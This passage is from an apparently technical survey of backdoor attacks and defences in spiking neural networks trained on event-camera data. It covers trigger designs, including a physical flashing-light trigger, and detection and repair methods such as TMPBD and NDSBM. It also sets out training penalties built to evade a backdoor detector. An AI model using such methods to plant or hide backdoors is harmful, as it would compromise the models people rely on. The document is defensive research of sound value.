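Five triggered inputs were therefore enough, even though at least one of the six suspects must have been clean. Rarer triggers are harder to handle. When only 1% of inputs had the trigger and some batches had none, Guan and colleagues pooled 20 batches and added a second detector, TeCo, which measures how consistently a prediction withstands different kinds of image corruption. For the ResNet-18, this left an ASR of 5.7% and reduced accuracy by 7.8 points. On the VGG-19, however, TeCo separated triggered from clean inputs no better than chance, and a version of the repair using only TeCo left an average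 ASR of 65.6%.

The repair depends on picking the right inputs. When Guan and colleagues chose the suspects at random, the average ASR stayed at 65.2% and accuracy fell by 8.6 points. A batch without triggers could give similar results, because the method still picks six suspects and deletes neurons based on them. It would be safer to run the method only after another test has found signs of a backdoor. A second backdoor whose trigger does not appear in the batch would probably survive. Because the method needs triggered inputs, the attacker will usually have fooled the model several times before the repair begins.

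## Spiking networks, event cameras and the first backdoors in them

Spiking networks send brief pulses, or spikes, between units over a series of time steps, whereas conventional networks pass continuous values. This can save a lot of energy on suitable hardware. Spiking networks suit event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of whole pictures. From 2022, researchers showed that attackers can plant backdoors in these networks too, using triggers that move, flicker or differ from one recording to the next. Most defences borrowed from conventional networks worked poorly against these attacks, partly because spiking networks work differently, though the small size of the test networks may also have contributed.

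### How a spiking neuron works

Each spiking neuron has a membrane potential, an internal value that builds up as input arrives and leaks away over time. When the potential reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the potential returns to a reset value. In the widely used leaky integrate-and-fire model, each time step consists of charging, firing and reset:

$$H_t = V_{t-1} + \frac{1}{\tau}\big(X_t - (V_{t-1} - V_{\text{reset}})\big)$$

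$$S_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } H_t \ge V_{\text{threshold}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$V_t = H_t\,(1 - S_t) + V_{\text{reset}}\, S_t$$

Here $X_t$ is the input at step $t$. Inside the network, it is the weighted sum of the spikes from the previous layer. $H_t$ is the potential after charging, $S_t$ is the neuron's output, and $V_t$ is the potential it carries into the next step. The time constant $\tau$ controls how quickly the potential follows the input.

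A neuron with a time constant of 2, a threshold of 1 and a reset value of 0 charges by averaging its old potential and the new input. Starting from 0, a constant input of 0.8 raises the potential to 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.75 over the first four steps. The potential keeps approaching 0.8 but never reaches the threshold, so the neuron never fires. With a constant input of 1.5, the potential is 0.75 after the first step and 1.125 after the second, so the neuron fires. It then resets to 0 and continues to fire at every second step.

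The network predicts the class whose output neuron has the highest firing rate, which is the share of time steps in which the neuron fires, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t S_t$. Over 16 steps, the neuron with an input of 1.5 fires eight times, a rate of 0.5. An input of 1.4 gives the same rate, and inputs of 0.1 and 0.8 both give a rate of zero. Two neurons can therefore have the same firing rate but quite different membrane potentials.

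Firing also complicates training. The usual algorithm uses the effect of a small change in each weight on the error, but a small change in a neuron's potential usually has no effect on whether it fires. If the potential is 0.95, raising it to 0.96 still produces no spike. With surrogate gradients, the network still computes its output with real spikes, but when the algorithm works backwards to adjust the weights, it treats the output as if it rose smoothly near the threshold. The algorithm can then keep raising the weights until the neuron fires. In *Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that backdoor attacks work so well on spiking networks too because they exploit the training process, which surrogate gradients make much the same for spiking and conventional networks.

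### Event cameras and the four datasets

Each pixel of an event camera independently compares the current brightness, on a logarithmic scale, with a stored reference value and outputs an event when the difference exceeds a threshold. The event consists of a time, the pixel's position and a polarity, which indicates whether the pixel became brighter or darker. A stationary camera pointed at a still scene produces almost no events.

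To feed a recording to a network, software usually divides it into time slices, called frames, and counts the events of each polarity at each pixel in each frame. With 16 frames of 128 by 128 pixels and two polarities, one recording becomes 524,288 numbers, compared with 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image.

*Sneaky Spikes* (Abad, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) tested its attacks on four datasets. The last column shows the accuracy of its networks without a backdoor.

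| Dataset | Classes | Training samples | Test samples | Origin | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVS128-Gesture | 11 | 1,176 | 288 | 29 people making hand gestures in three kinds of lighting | 92.5% |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 10 | 9,000 | 1,000 | CIFAR-10 images | 68.3% |
| N-Caltech101 | 101 | 8,709 | 823 | Caltech101 photographs of objects | 75.5% |
| N-MNIST | 10 | 60,000 | 10,000 | MNIST digits | 99.4% |

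Only DVS128-Gesture shows real movement. For the others, researchers displayed existing images on a monitor and recorded them with an event camera, adding motion to produce events. The training set size given for N-Caltech101 is probably the size of the whole dataset, since the original Caltech101 has only about 9,100 images.

Some of the test sets are so small that results are imprecise. In DVS128-Gesture, each recording accounts for 0.35 percentage points of the measured accuracy. N-Caltech101 has about eight test samples per class.

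### Static, moving, smart and dynamic triggers

The attacker in *Sneaky Spikes* is a training service that receives a client's data and returns a backdoored model. At each pixel and frame, a visible trigger can show no events, events of one polarity, events of the other, or both. This gives the attacker fewer colours than ordinary images do, but the trigger can also change over time.

The static trigger is a square that keeps the same position and polarity in every frame. The moving trigger is a similar square that shifts two pixels sideways each frame. A square covering 1% of the frame worked reliably only on N-MNIST, while one covering 10% could work on all four datasets. In settings chosen because the attack worked well, the static trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 99.3% to 100% and the moving one 95.8% to 100%. Clean accuracy stayed within about one point of the figures in the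 table above.

To choose the smart trigger's position and polarity, Abad and colleagues divided the frame into nine regions and counted the changes in each across all the samples they planned to poison. They found that the trigger worked best in the most active region, with the polarity that was least common there. They attribute its failure on DVS128-Gesture to having too few samples to locate the right region.

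The dynamic trigger is different for every recording and every frame. The attacker generates it with a spiking autoencoder, a network that here takes a recording and outputs a pattern of the same size:

1. Pass a clean recording $x$ through the autoencoder $g$ to get a pattern $g(x)$.
2. Limit every value in the pattern to between $-\gamma$ and $\gamma$, and add the pattern to the recording.
3. Adjust the autoencoder so that the classifier $f$ assigns the altered recording to the target class $t$.
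4. Train the classifier at the same time, on both clean and altered recordings.

The classifier's training minimises

$$\sum_i \Big[\alpha\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big) + (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}\big(f(x_i + g(x_i)),\, t\big)\Big],$$

where $y_i$ is the correct class and $\mathcal{L}$ is the mean squared error. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to clean accuracy, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the trigger stronger but easier to see.

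On N-MNIST, the dynamic trigger had an ASR of 100% in every setting. On DVS128-Gesture, its ASR was at least 95% except when $\alpha$ was 0.9. CIFAR10-DVS was harder, because raising $\gamma$ increased the ASR but lowered clean accuracy. The loss of accuracy may be larger than *Sneaky Spikes* suggests. When Li and colleagues repeated the attack on DVS128-Gesture with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, the ASR was 100%, but clean accuracy averaged 84.7%, compared with 97.7% for models without a backdoor. Clean accuracy also varied widely among the ten backdoored models.

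To measure how visible the triggers were, Abad and colleagues showed 25 people sets of four DVS128-Gesture samples and asked them to pick the one with a trigger. On average, 51% found the static trigger, 73% the moving one and 84% the smart one. Only 4% found the dynamic trigger at $\gamma = 0.01$, but 96% found it at $\gamma = 0.1$. The 4% is one person, fewer than the six or so expected from random guessing, so something about the clean samples may have misled people. The result still suggests that the trigger was very hard to see.

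A camera may be unable to produce a trigger this faint. Event cameras output whole events, so if a frame contains plain event counts, no scene could change a count by 0.01. The attacker would have to alter the frames after the software made them, and the defender could in principle erase the trigger by rounding every count to a whole number.

Attackers can also split a trigger over time. In federated learning, many devices train on their own data and a server averages the resulting models. In *Time-Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Spiking Learning* (Abad, Picek and Urbieta, 2024), each malicious device poisons a different part of the recording, and the attacker then uses the whole trigger on the finished model. With two malicious devices, the ASR reached 100% on N-MNIST and CIFAR10-DVS, but at most 51% on DVS128-Gesture. *Spikewhisper* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) also changes the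 trigger's polarity from one part to the next. On N-MNIST, its complete static trigger had an ASR above 99% at a point in training when each part alone had less than 2%. Among more recent attacks, *T-Backdoor* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026) changes only the timing of events, and *BadSNN* (2026) exploits the settings of the neurons.

### Triggering a real camera with light

The static trigger would not work in front of a real event camera. A bright patch produces events when it appears, but the pixels then adopt the new brightness as their reference and produce no more events. *Flashy Backdoor* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2024) solved this with a flashing light. Its trigger fills the frame for an instant, then leaves at least one frame clear so the pixels can adjust before the next flash.

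They first tested the idea digitally on DVS128-Gesture, adding the trigger to 10% of the training samples. A full-frame trigger in only the first of the 16 frames gave an ASR of 19%, but two frames at the start gave 99%. Triggers near the end of a recording worked less well, perhaps because membrane potentials had less time to build up. At the end of a recording, eight consecutive frames gave an ASR of 86%, while five frames with gaps between them gave 100%.

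The physical test used models trained with digital triggers only. Four people made the gestures in front of a different event camera, and in 78 of the recordings someone flashed a household torch or a red laser pointer at the lens. The torch had to be about 20 cm away because its beam spread out, but the laser worked from various distances.

Models trained on three flashes with events of both polarities had the highest ASR, 97.9%. Real flashes also mostly produced events of both polarities, and models trained on triggers with only one polarity had average ASRs between 38% and 66%. A model without a backdoor assigned 9% of the flashed recordings to the target class, so the flash alone does not explain the attack's success. But the flash did reduce that model's accuracy from 76% to 62%, so anyone who can shine a light at the camera can cause some errors without a backdoor.

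### How conventional defences did

Abad and colleagues adapted four defences to spiking networks. One was STRIP, which blends a suspect input with clean ones and checks whether the model's prediction stays unusually stable. On event data, the scores of clean and triggered inputs overlapped, or triggered inputs scored higher, whereas STRIP relies on them scoring lower. Another, spectral signatures, looks for outliers in the network's internal response to the training data, removes them and retrains the network. It removed some legitimate samples and left poisoned ones, so the attack success rate hardly changed.

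ABS flagged clean models as backdoored, and when it flagged a backdoored model, it identified the wrong target class. Abad and colleagues attribute this to the lack of ReLU activations. ABS relies on turning points that ReLU produces in the output as a neuron's activation rises, whereas a spiking neuron outputs only 0 or 1. A version by Li and colleagues instead classified every model as clean, so the details of the adaptation evidently matter too.

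With event-camera data, Neural Cleanse must find a trigger among hundreds of thousands of values spread over time, and Li and colleagues argue that binary spikes give the search little guidance. Their version of Neural Cleanse gave the same answer for every model trained on a given dataset, whether or not the model had a backdoor. It reported no backdoor in any DVS128-Gesture model, and always named class 2 for CIFAR10-DVS and class 89 for N-Caltech101.

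Fine-Pruning did better. Riaño and colleagues pruned 80% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer and fine-tuned the network for a few passes. The table shows their results in percent for a static square covering 30% of every frame and for a full-frame trigger in six frames.

| Dataset and trigger | ASR before | ASR, pruning only | ASR, fine-tuning only | ASR, both | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy, pruning only | Clean accuracy, both |
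|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVS128-Gesture, static | 99 | 9 | 69 | 18 | 91 | 24 | 86 |
| DVS128-Gesture, full-frame | 100 | 100 | 47 | 15 | 90 | 48 | 87 |
| N-MNIST, static | 100 | 99 | 100 | 33 | 99 | 89 | 99 |
| N-MNIST, full-frame | 100 | 70 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 89 | 99 |
| CIFAR10-DVS, static | 96 | 71 | 85 | 29 | 67 | 33 | 65 |
| CIFAR10-DVS, full-frame | 96 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 63 | 11 | 63 |

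Pruning alone was useless on two of the three datasets. In the last row, accuracy after pruning was 11%, about chance for ten classes, and the ASR was 100%, so the network was probably assigning almost everything to the target class. The combination was much more effective. It reduced the ASR of both triggers on DVS128-Gesture to below 20% while lowering accuracy by three to five points, so conventional defences can work on spiking networks. But the combination needs labels, and it had no effect on the full-frame trigger on the other two datasets.

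Li and colleagues say that pruning damages spiking networks because these networks store information in the precise timing of spikes, which makes nearly every neuron indispensable. The N-MNIST results fit this explanation poorly, since those networks kept an accuracy of 89% after losing 80% of one layer. The damage may have as much to do with a network's small size as with its use of spikes. The CIFAR10-DVS network in *Sneaky Spikes* has only two convolutional layers, and when Fine-Pruning failed on a small conventional network, the developers of Neural Attention Distillation suspected that the network had too few spare neurons. Testing a conventional network of the same size on the same frames would help separate the effect of size from that of spikes.

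An attacker who expects Fine-Pruning can also avoid it. Abad and colleagues took a clean model, froze its last convolutional layer and trained the backdoor into the other layers. After Fine-Pruning, the ASR was 100% on CIFAR10-DVS and had risen from 79% to 89% on DVS128-Gesture.

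## Detecting backdoors in spiking networks without data

Labelled event recordings are scarce, so a detector that needs only the trained model would be especially useful for spiking networks. In 2025, Li and colleagues adapted MM-BD to these networks by replacing its logits with membrane potentials. Their method, Temporal Membrane Potential Backdoor Detection (TMPBD), detected 88 of 90 backdoored models and identified the correct target class for 86 of them. It flagged four of 30 clean models, which is a high rate if backdoors are rare. Li and colleagues did not test it against the strongest attack known to evade MM-BD.

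### Why firing rates hide the backdoor

In a spiking network, the nearest equivalent of a logit is an output neuron's firing rate, so a direct version of MM-BD would search for the input that gives one class the largest lead in firing rate. But over 16 time steps, a firing rate can take only 17 values, from 0 to 1. If the search can make any class's neurons fire at every step while all the others stay silent, every class has a maximum margin of exactly 1, so the target class does not stand out.

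Li and colleagues compared a clean DVS128-Gesture model with one that had a static-trigger backdoor. On test recordings without the trigger, the two models had similar average firing rates, but the target class's average membrane potential was clearly higher in the backdoored model. The proposed explanation is the overfitting that MM-BD also relies on. This overfitting raises the target class's potential on ordinary inputs, but not by enough to produce many extra spikes.

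TMPBD therefore measures confidence in class $c$ by the average membrane potential over time:

$$\bar{V}_c(x) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} V_{c,t}(x)$$

Here $V_{c,t}(x)$ is the potential at step $t$ in the last spiking layer when the input is $x$. These networks have several output neurons per class that vote on the prediction, so the method also averages over these neurons.

This measure can distinguish between neurons that never fire. With a time constant of 2 and a threshold of 1, neurons with constant inputs of 0.8 and 0.1 both have a firing rate of zero, but their average potentials over the first four steps are 0.61 and 0.08, respectively.

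For neurons that fire, the result depends on when one reads the potential. With an input of 1.5, the same neuron fires every second step, and its average potential is 0.94 when read just before each reset but 0.38 when read just after. Li and colleagues describe the potential as never exceeding the threshold, which fits only the reading after the reset. In that case, a neuron that fires half the time can have a lower average than one that never fires. This makes the measure an odd stand-in for confidence, and the main argument for using it is that it works.

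They also tried using the highest potential a neuron reaches instead of the average. On DVS128-Gesture, this correctly classified 80% of clean models and 90% of those with a static trigger, compared with 90% and 100% for the average. Both versions detected every dynamic trigger. If each group had ten models, as in the main experiments, the average classified only two more models correctly.

### The search and the test

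TMPBD works as follows:

1. For each class, create three synthetic recordings filled with random values, in the same format as a real recording.
2. Adjust each recording over 5,000 steps to increase the class's lead in average potential, and keep the largest lead found:

$$r_c = \max_x \Big[\bar{V}_c(x) - \max_{k \neq c} \bar{V}_k(x)\Big]$$

3. Set aside the largest of these margins and compute its p-value from the others, as MM-BD does.
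4. If the p-value is below 0.05, report a backdoor and name the class with the largest margin as its target.

The published p-value formula raises the fitted probability to the power $K$, the number of classes, whereas MM-BD uses $K-1$. Using $K$ makes the test very slightly stricter.

Li and colleagues argue that the search is guaranteed to reach at least a local maximum. Their argument, taken from MM-BD, requires that a small change in the input have only a small effect on the margin. This is not true of a spiking network, where a tiny change can push a neuron in an early layer over its threshold, and the extra spike then shifts the potentials in later layers by a fixed amount. The search may therefore get stuck at a poor result. Three starting points might be too few to make up for this, since MM-BD used 30 on conventional networks.

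The search is also slow. For a DVS128-Gesture model, it took 14.5 minutes on a current high-end graphics card, compared with 18.75 minutes to train the model. Li and colleagues assume that the defender lacks the computing power to train a spiking network. Such a defender might struggle to run TMPBD too, although TMPBD needs much less memory than training. Each class has its own search, so a defender with enough hardware could run all 11 at once. Run one after another, the searches for the 101 classes of N-Caltech101 would take over two hours if each took as long as a DVS128-Gesture search.

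### Results on 120 models

The main experiments used 40 models for each of three datasets. Of each 40, ten were clean and ten were backdoored with each of the static, moving and dynamic triggers from Abad and colleagues. The static and moving triggers covered 10% of the frame, and the static one appeared in 10% of the training samples. The ten models in each backdoored group all had different target classes, so a detector could not do well by always naming the same class.

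Li and colleagues left out the smart trigger because its attack success rate (ASR) fell below 100% on at least one dataset. This probably made the test easier, because TMPBD detects the same kind of overfitting as MM-BD, which had been much less reliable against weak attacks.

They compared TMPBD with four detectors adapted from conventional networks. Neural Cleanse and ABS used 50 clean recordings per class, while neuron simulation and MM-BD used none. Neuron simulation, the first half of their version of ABS, reports a backdoor if synthetic inputs can drive any output neuron to an unusually high firing rate. Their version of MM-BD uses firing rates as logits.

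Each number in the table is out of ten models. For clean models, it is how many the method passed as clean. For backdoored models, the first number is how many the method flagged, and the second is how many it flagged with the right target class.

| Dataset and trigger | Neural Cleanse | ABS | Neuron simulation | MM-BD | TMPBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DVS128-Gesture, clean | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
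| DVS128-Gesture, static | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 |
| DVS128-Gesture, moving | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 1 | 8 / 1 | 10 / 10 |
| DVS128-Gesture, dynamic | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 10 / 10 |
| CIFAR10-DVS, clean | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| CIFAR10-DVS, static | 10 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 |
| CIFAR10-DVS, moving | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 10 / 10 |
| CIFAR10-DVS, dynamic | 10 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 10 / 10 |
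| N-Caltech101, clean | 0 | 10 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| N-Caltech101, static | 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 9 / 9 |
| N-Caltech101, moving | 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 7 / 0 | 9 / 7 |
| N-Caltech101, dynamic | 10 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 5 / 5 | 10 / 10 |

Neural Cleanse flagged 50 backdoored models, but this means little, because it also flagged every clean model on the same two datasets. Its fixed answer for CIFAR10-DVS was right only when the target happened to be class 2. (The paper's text says it gave this answer for all CIFAR10-DVS models, but its results list those with moving triggers as undetected. One of the two must be wrong.)

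Neuron simulation flagged 48 backdoored models but identified the right target for only three. This may be partly because of how it defines an "unusually high" firing rate. The cut-off is the 95th percentile of firing rates. If that percentile is calculated over the neurons of the model being tested, some of them will exceed it in almost any model unless the highest rates are tied.

The comparison with MM-BD is the most informative, because the two methods had the same number of starting points and steps and differed mainly in what they measured. MM-BD, using firing rates, flagged 26 backdoored models and identified eight targets correctly. TMPBD, using membrane potentials, flagged 88 and identified 86 targets correctly. This is good evidence that membrane potentials carry information about the backdoor that firing rates lose. It is weaker evidence that MM-BD itself does not suit spiking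 networks, because the total input to each output neuron, a continuous value that never resets, might have been a better substitute for a logit than the firing rate.

The results for the other baselines may also depend on how Li and colleagues adapted them. Miah and colleagues' later version of Neural Cleanse detected most of the backdoors they tried on N-MNIST.

TMPBD's weakest result was for moving triggers on N-Caltech101, where it flagged nine of ten models but identified the right target class in only seven. Since it always picks the class with the largest margin, a harmless class must have had the largest margin in the other two. Those two detections were correct but may have been lucky, because a harmless class with a large margin is also what makes TMPBD flag a clean model. Li and colleagues elsewhere report 100% accuracy in identifying the target, which holds for DVS128-Gesture and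 CIFAR10-DVS but not for N-Caltech101.

A defender can limit a repair to inputs that the model assigns to the target class, so misidentifying that class would lead the defender to apply the repair to the wrong inputs. The N-Caltech101 results may also depend on the network, since TMPBD missed every backdoor on that dataset when Miah and colleagues retested it in 2026 with a different network.

### False alarms

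TMPBD flagged four of the 30 clean models, or 13%, although a threshold of 0.05 should flag about 5%. With so few models, the true rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%. Li and colleagues also measured what happens at stricter thresholds:

| Threshold | DVS128-Gesture: backdoored flagged | DVS128-Gesture: clean flagged | CIFAR10-DVS: backdoored flagged | CIFAR10-DVS: clean flagged | N-Caltech101: backdoored flagged | N-Caltech101: clean flagged |
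|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 100% | 20% | 100% | 20% | 95% | 10% |
| 0.02 | 95% | 20% | 100% | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 90% | 10% | 100% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 0.005 | 85% | 10% | 95% | 10% | 90% | 0% |

In the first row, TMPBD flags 20% of clean DVS128-Gesture models, compared with 10% in the main comparison. The detection rates here also change in steps of five points, which suggests 20 backdoored models per dataset instead of 30. The two sets of figures may come from different groups of models or from separate runs.

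At a threshold of 0.005, TMPBD should flag one clean model in 200. It flagged two of 30, assuming each dataset again had ten clean models, so the p-values are not reliable as probabilities. As with MM-BD, this is probably because most of these tasks have too few classes for a good estimate of what is normal.

Suppose one model in 100 is backdoored and TMPBD catches every backdoored model. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it also flags about ten of the 99 clean models, so only about 9% of the flagged models are backdoored. At 20%, it flags about 20 clean models, and the share falls to about 5%.

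For half of all alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1%. Showing that a detector is that reliable would require testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm, ten times as many as Li and colleagues had. A false alarm comes from the model's own margins, so running TMPBD again on a flagged model would probably not help much, and a different kind of test would be more useful.

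If TMPBD performs as well as it did in the main experiments, passing the test lowers the chance that a model has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.03%. The method is therefore more useful for ruling out backdoors than for confirming them, at least for a user who can easily replace a flagged model.

Uneven training data could also cause false alarms, as it did for MM-BD. Li and colleagues tested this by training clean DVS128-Gesture models with 90 samples in every class but one and varying the number in the remaining class. TMPBD's result did not change. But they seem to have stopped at about twice as many samples, reasoning that greater imbalance would ruin the model's accuracy, and MM-BD gave false alarms only when the imbalance was severe. N-Caltech101 is a harder test because its source, Caltech101, has about 40 images in some classes and 800 in others. TMPBD flagged one of the ten clean models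 there, so even large differences in class size do not always cause false alarms.

### Attacks designed to evade TMPBD

An attacker who controls training can add a penalty that discourages the behaviour TMPBD looks for. Li and colleagues tried two such penalties, where $a$ is the target class, $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $\mathbb{E}_x$ is an average over the training data:

$$\text{Amplitude suppression:}\quad \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x \big|\bar{V}_a(x)\big|$$

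$$\text{Peak alignment:}\quad \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_x \max\Big(0,\ \bar{V}_a(x) - \max_{k \neq a} \bar{V}_k(x)\Big)$$

The first keeps the target class's average potential close to zero. The second stops it from rising above that of every other class. Both experiments used a static trigger on DVS128-Gesture.

Weak penalties did not hide the backdoor. When amplitude suppression was strong enough to evade TMPBD, it lowered clean accuracy by 17.4 points and the ASR by 95.8 points, so the backdoor hardly worked. Peak alignment lowered clean accuracy by 27.1 points and the ASR by 28.8 points. An attacker might accept the remaining ASR of around 70%, but a buyer would probably notice the loss of accuracy.

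These attacks are poor tests of TMPBD because their penalties act on the training data, whereas TMPBD measures margins on synthetic recordings. Peak alignment, for example, penalises a high potential for the target class even on recordings that belong to that class. This makes ordinary classification harder and lowers the maximum margin only indirectly, if at all.

The attacks in *MM-BD* target the detector more directly because they lower the maximum margin itself. Li and colleagues mention the stronger one, which evaded MM-BD, but do not report testing it. They consider it impractical because of the computation it requires, although an attacker would need to do that computation only once. They also note that nobody seems to have explored evasions specific to spiking networks, such as spreading the backdoor's effect over time.

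### All-to-all attacks and N-MNIST

Like MM-BD, TMPBD has no normal margins to compare with in an all-to-all attack. To test whether the margins were still informative, Li and colleagues trained ten DVS128-Gesture models in which a static trigger made the model classify each gesture as the next one, and compared their margins with those of ten clean models. The area under the ROC curve was 0.84, so a randomly chosen target class has a larger margin than a randomly chosen clean class 84% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

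MM-BD had separated the two groups almost perfectly on conventional networks. But the attack on spiking networks was much weaker, with an average ASR of 64%, and a stronger one might be easier to detect. Making one was surprisingly difficult. Doubling the share of poisoned samples reduced the ASR to 12%, and an all-to-all version of the dynamic trigger did not work at all.

As with MM-BD, setting a threshold for these margins requires clean models for the same task. Li and colleagues assume the defender has no such models, so their solution for all-to-all attacks does not apply in the setting the method was designed for.

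The same is true of tuning the threshold to reduce false alarms. A defender can choose a stricter threshold in advance, but would need known clean and backdoored models to tell that 0.02 works well for CIFAR10-DVS, or that 0.005 removes the false alarms on N-Caltech101.

On N-MNIST, the default settings fail because a few pixels can be enough to identify a digit, which creates intrinsic backdoors. Li and colleagues tried different numbers of search steps and synthetic recordings, and with the best combination they classified up to 97% of models correctly. They suspect that the margin grows at a different speed for a planted backdoor than for a natural feature. If so, stopping the search at the right moment could separate the two even when their final margins are similar.

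But finding that moment again requires models already known to be clean or backdoored. The 97% is also the best result from many combinations of settings, so the same settings would probably do worse on new models. A defender with an unfamiliar task could not know whether 5,000 steps and three recordings were a sensible choice.

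## Repairing spiking networks without labels

Alongside their detector, Li and colleagues proposed a method for repairing backdoored spiking networks, called Neural Dendrites Suppression Backdoor Mitigation (NDSBM). It limits the input to neurons in the convolutional layers, using a small set of clean, unlabelled recordings to choose the limits. NDSBM lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) of the dynamic trigger from 100% to 8.4%, but left it at about 30% for static and moving triggers and often greatly reduced accuracy on clean inputs. Using the repaired network only for suspicious inputs avoids most of that loss, as long as the detector identifies the right target class.

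### Clamping what reaches a neuron

TMPBD checks for an inflated membrane potential in the last layer. Li and colleagues think this inflation builds up from slightly raised outputs in earlier layers, where the network picks up the trigger, so they try to limit it in those layers.

MM-BM does something similar in conventional networks by capping activations, but capping can't work on spikes because they always have the value 1. Li and colleagues also rule out clamping the membrane potential, on the grounds that the reset value and the threshold already confine it. The threshold does limit the potential from above, but the potential can fall below the reset value. In their neuron model, a neuron with a time constant of 2 and a reset value of 0 drops from 0 to −1 if it receives an input of −2.

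NDSBM therefore clamps the neuron's input $X_t$ between a floor $F$ and a ceiling $C$ before the neuron charges:

$$H_t = V_{t-1} + \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\max\big(F, \min(C, X_t)\big) - (V_{t-1} - V_{\text{reset}})\Big)$$

The ceiling determines how often a neuron can fire. With a time constant of 2, a threshold of 1 and a reset value of 0, a ceiling of 2 allows a spike at every step, a ceiling of 1.5 at every second step, and a ceiling of 1.2 at every third. A ceiling below 1 silences the neuron. The floor limits how far negative inputs can push the potential down, which also limits how long the neuron takes to recover.

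### Inputs are not weights

Li and colleagues describe NDSBM as clamping "neural dendrites", their term for the weights of the connections between neurons. They argue that because a spike has the value 1, the input a connection delivers equals its weight. This is true for a single spike, but a neuron's total input is the sum $X_t = \sum_j W_{ij} S_{j,t}$, and many spikes can arrive in the same time step.

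Suppose the ceiling is 1.2 and three spikes arrive over connections with weights of 0.5 each. The sum is 1.5, so the clamp cuts it to 1.2, even though every weight is below the ceiling. If two spikes arrive over connections with weights of 2 and −1, the sum is 1 and the clamp does nothing. Clamping the weight of 2 to 1.2 would have changed the sum to 0.2.

Single spikes are probably the exception in practice. In *Classify DVS128 Gesture*, fangwei123456 builds the standard network for this dataset, which closely resembles the one in the NDSBM experiments. It has five convolutional blocks, each with 128 channels and 3-by-3 filters, so each neuron from the second block on has up to 1,152 input connections. In the first block, the inputs are event counts, which can exceed 1. Batch normalisation then rescales and shifts each weighted sum of inputs before it reaches the neuron, so even a lone spike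 would not deliver exactly the weight of its connection.

The paper also says the clamped weights connect the first two convolutional layers of each block, but blocks of this design have only one convolutional layer. The clamp is presumably between that layer and its neurons.

NDSBM is thus closer to MM-BM than its name suggests. Both leave every weight unchanged. NDSBM responds only to the total input, so it cannot filter out the particular weights that carry the backdoor, contrary to what Li and colleagues suggest.

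### Choosing the limits

The procedure is as follows:

1. Add a clamp to each convolutional block, with limits so wide that they have no effect.
2. Run the clean recordings through the original and the clamped network, and record the average membrane potential for each class.
3. Adjust the ceilings and floors to reduce a loss that rewards narrow limits and is meant to keep the potentials unchanged.
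4. Repeat, which gradually narrows the limits. The experiments used 50 passes through the recordings.

For a DVS128-Gesture model this took 2.4 minutes, about a sixth of the time that TMPBD needed. The published loss is

$$\frac{1}{|D|\,|Y|} \sum_{x \in D} \sum_{c \in Y} \Big[\bar{V}^{\text{clamp}}_c(x)^2 - \bar{V}_c(x)^2\Big] + \lambda \sum_l \big(\|C_l\|_2 + \|F_l\|_2\big),$$

where $D$ is the set of clean recordings, $Y$ the set of classes, and $\bar{V}_c$ the average potential for class $c$. $C_l$ and $F_l$ contain the ceilings and floors for block $l$. The correct class appears nowhere in the loss.

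As printed, however, the first term does not keep the potentials unchanged. The limits do not affect the original potentials, so the only way to reduce this term is to shrink the clamped potentials towards zero. If a class had an average potential of 0.6, leaving it at 0.6 would contribute 0 to the loss. Reducing it to 0.2 would lower the loss by contributing 0.04 − 0.36 = −0.32.

MM-BM's loss in *MM-BD* squares the difference between the clamped and original outputs. In the same example, the unchanged potential would add 0 to the loss and the reduced one would add 0.16. The formula for NDSBM is probably a misprint, since a network pushed towards zero potentials would be unlikely to keep the accuracy that Li and colleagues report. Their code is public, so anyone reimplementing the method can check the loss there first.

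The paper also doesn't explain how to set $\lambda$ without labels. MM-BM adjusts it according to accuracy on labelled images, which an NDSBM user doesn't have.

Even with the squared difference, matching potentials would not guarantee the same predictions, because those depend on firing rates, and neurons with the same average potential can fire at very different rates. This could explain some of the accuracy that NDSBM loses.

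### Results on DVS128-Gesture

Li and colleagues tested repair only on DVS128-Gesture, with ten clean models and ten backdoored models for each trigger. Every method used 20 clean recordings per class, and fine-tuning and a spiking version of MM-BM also used the labels. This version of MM-BM caps the same inputs as NDSBM and uses the labels to target 85% accuracy. Self-tuning fine-tunes the model on its own predictions.

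The first table shows the ASR in percent, as the mean and standard deviation over ten models. Two variants of NDSBM show what the floor contributes. One has only a ceiling, and the other has a floor equal to the negative of the ceiling. The last row shows the combined pipeline, which uses TMPBD to decide which inputs the clamped network handles.

| Repair | Labels | Static | Moving | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
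| None | – | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 100.0 ± 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | 4.4 ± 11.3 | 5.9 ± 13.0 | 3.3 ± 4.5 |
| MM-BM, spiking version | Yes | 46.1 ± 33.3 | 18.3 ± 19.0 | 1.4 ± 2.5 |
| Self-tuning | No | 9.1 ± 20.3 | 15.7 ± 19.7 | 25.6 ± 20.2 |
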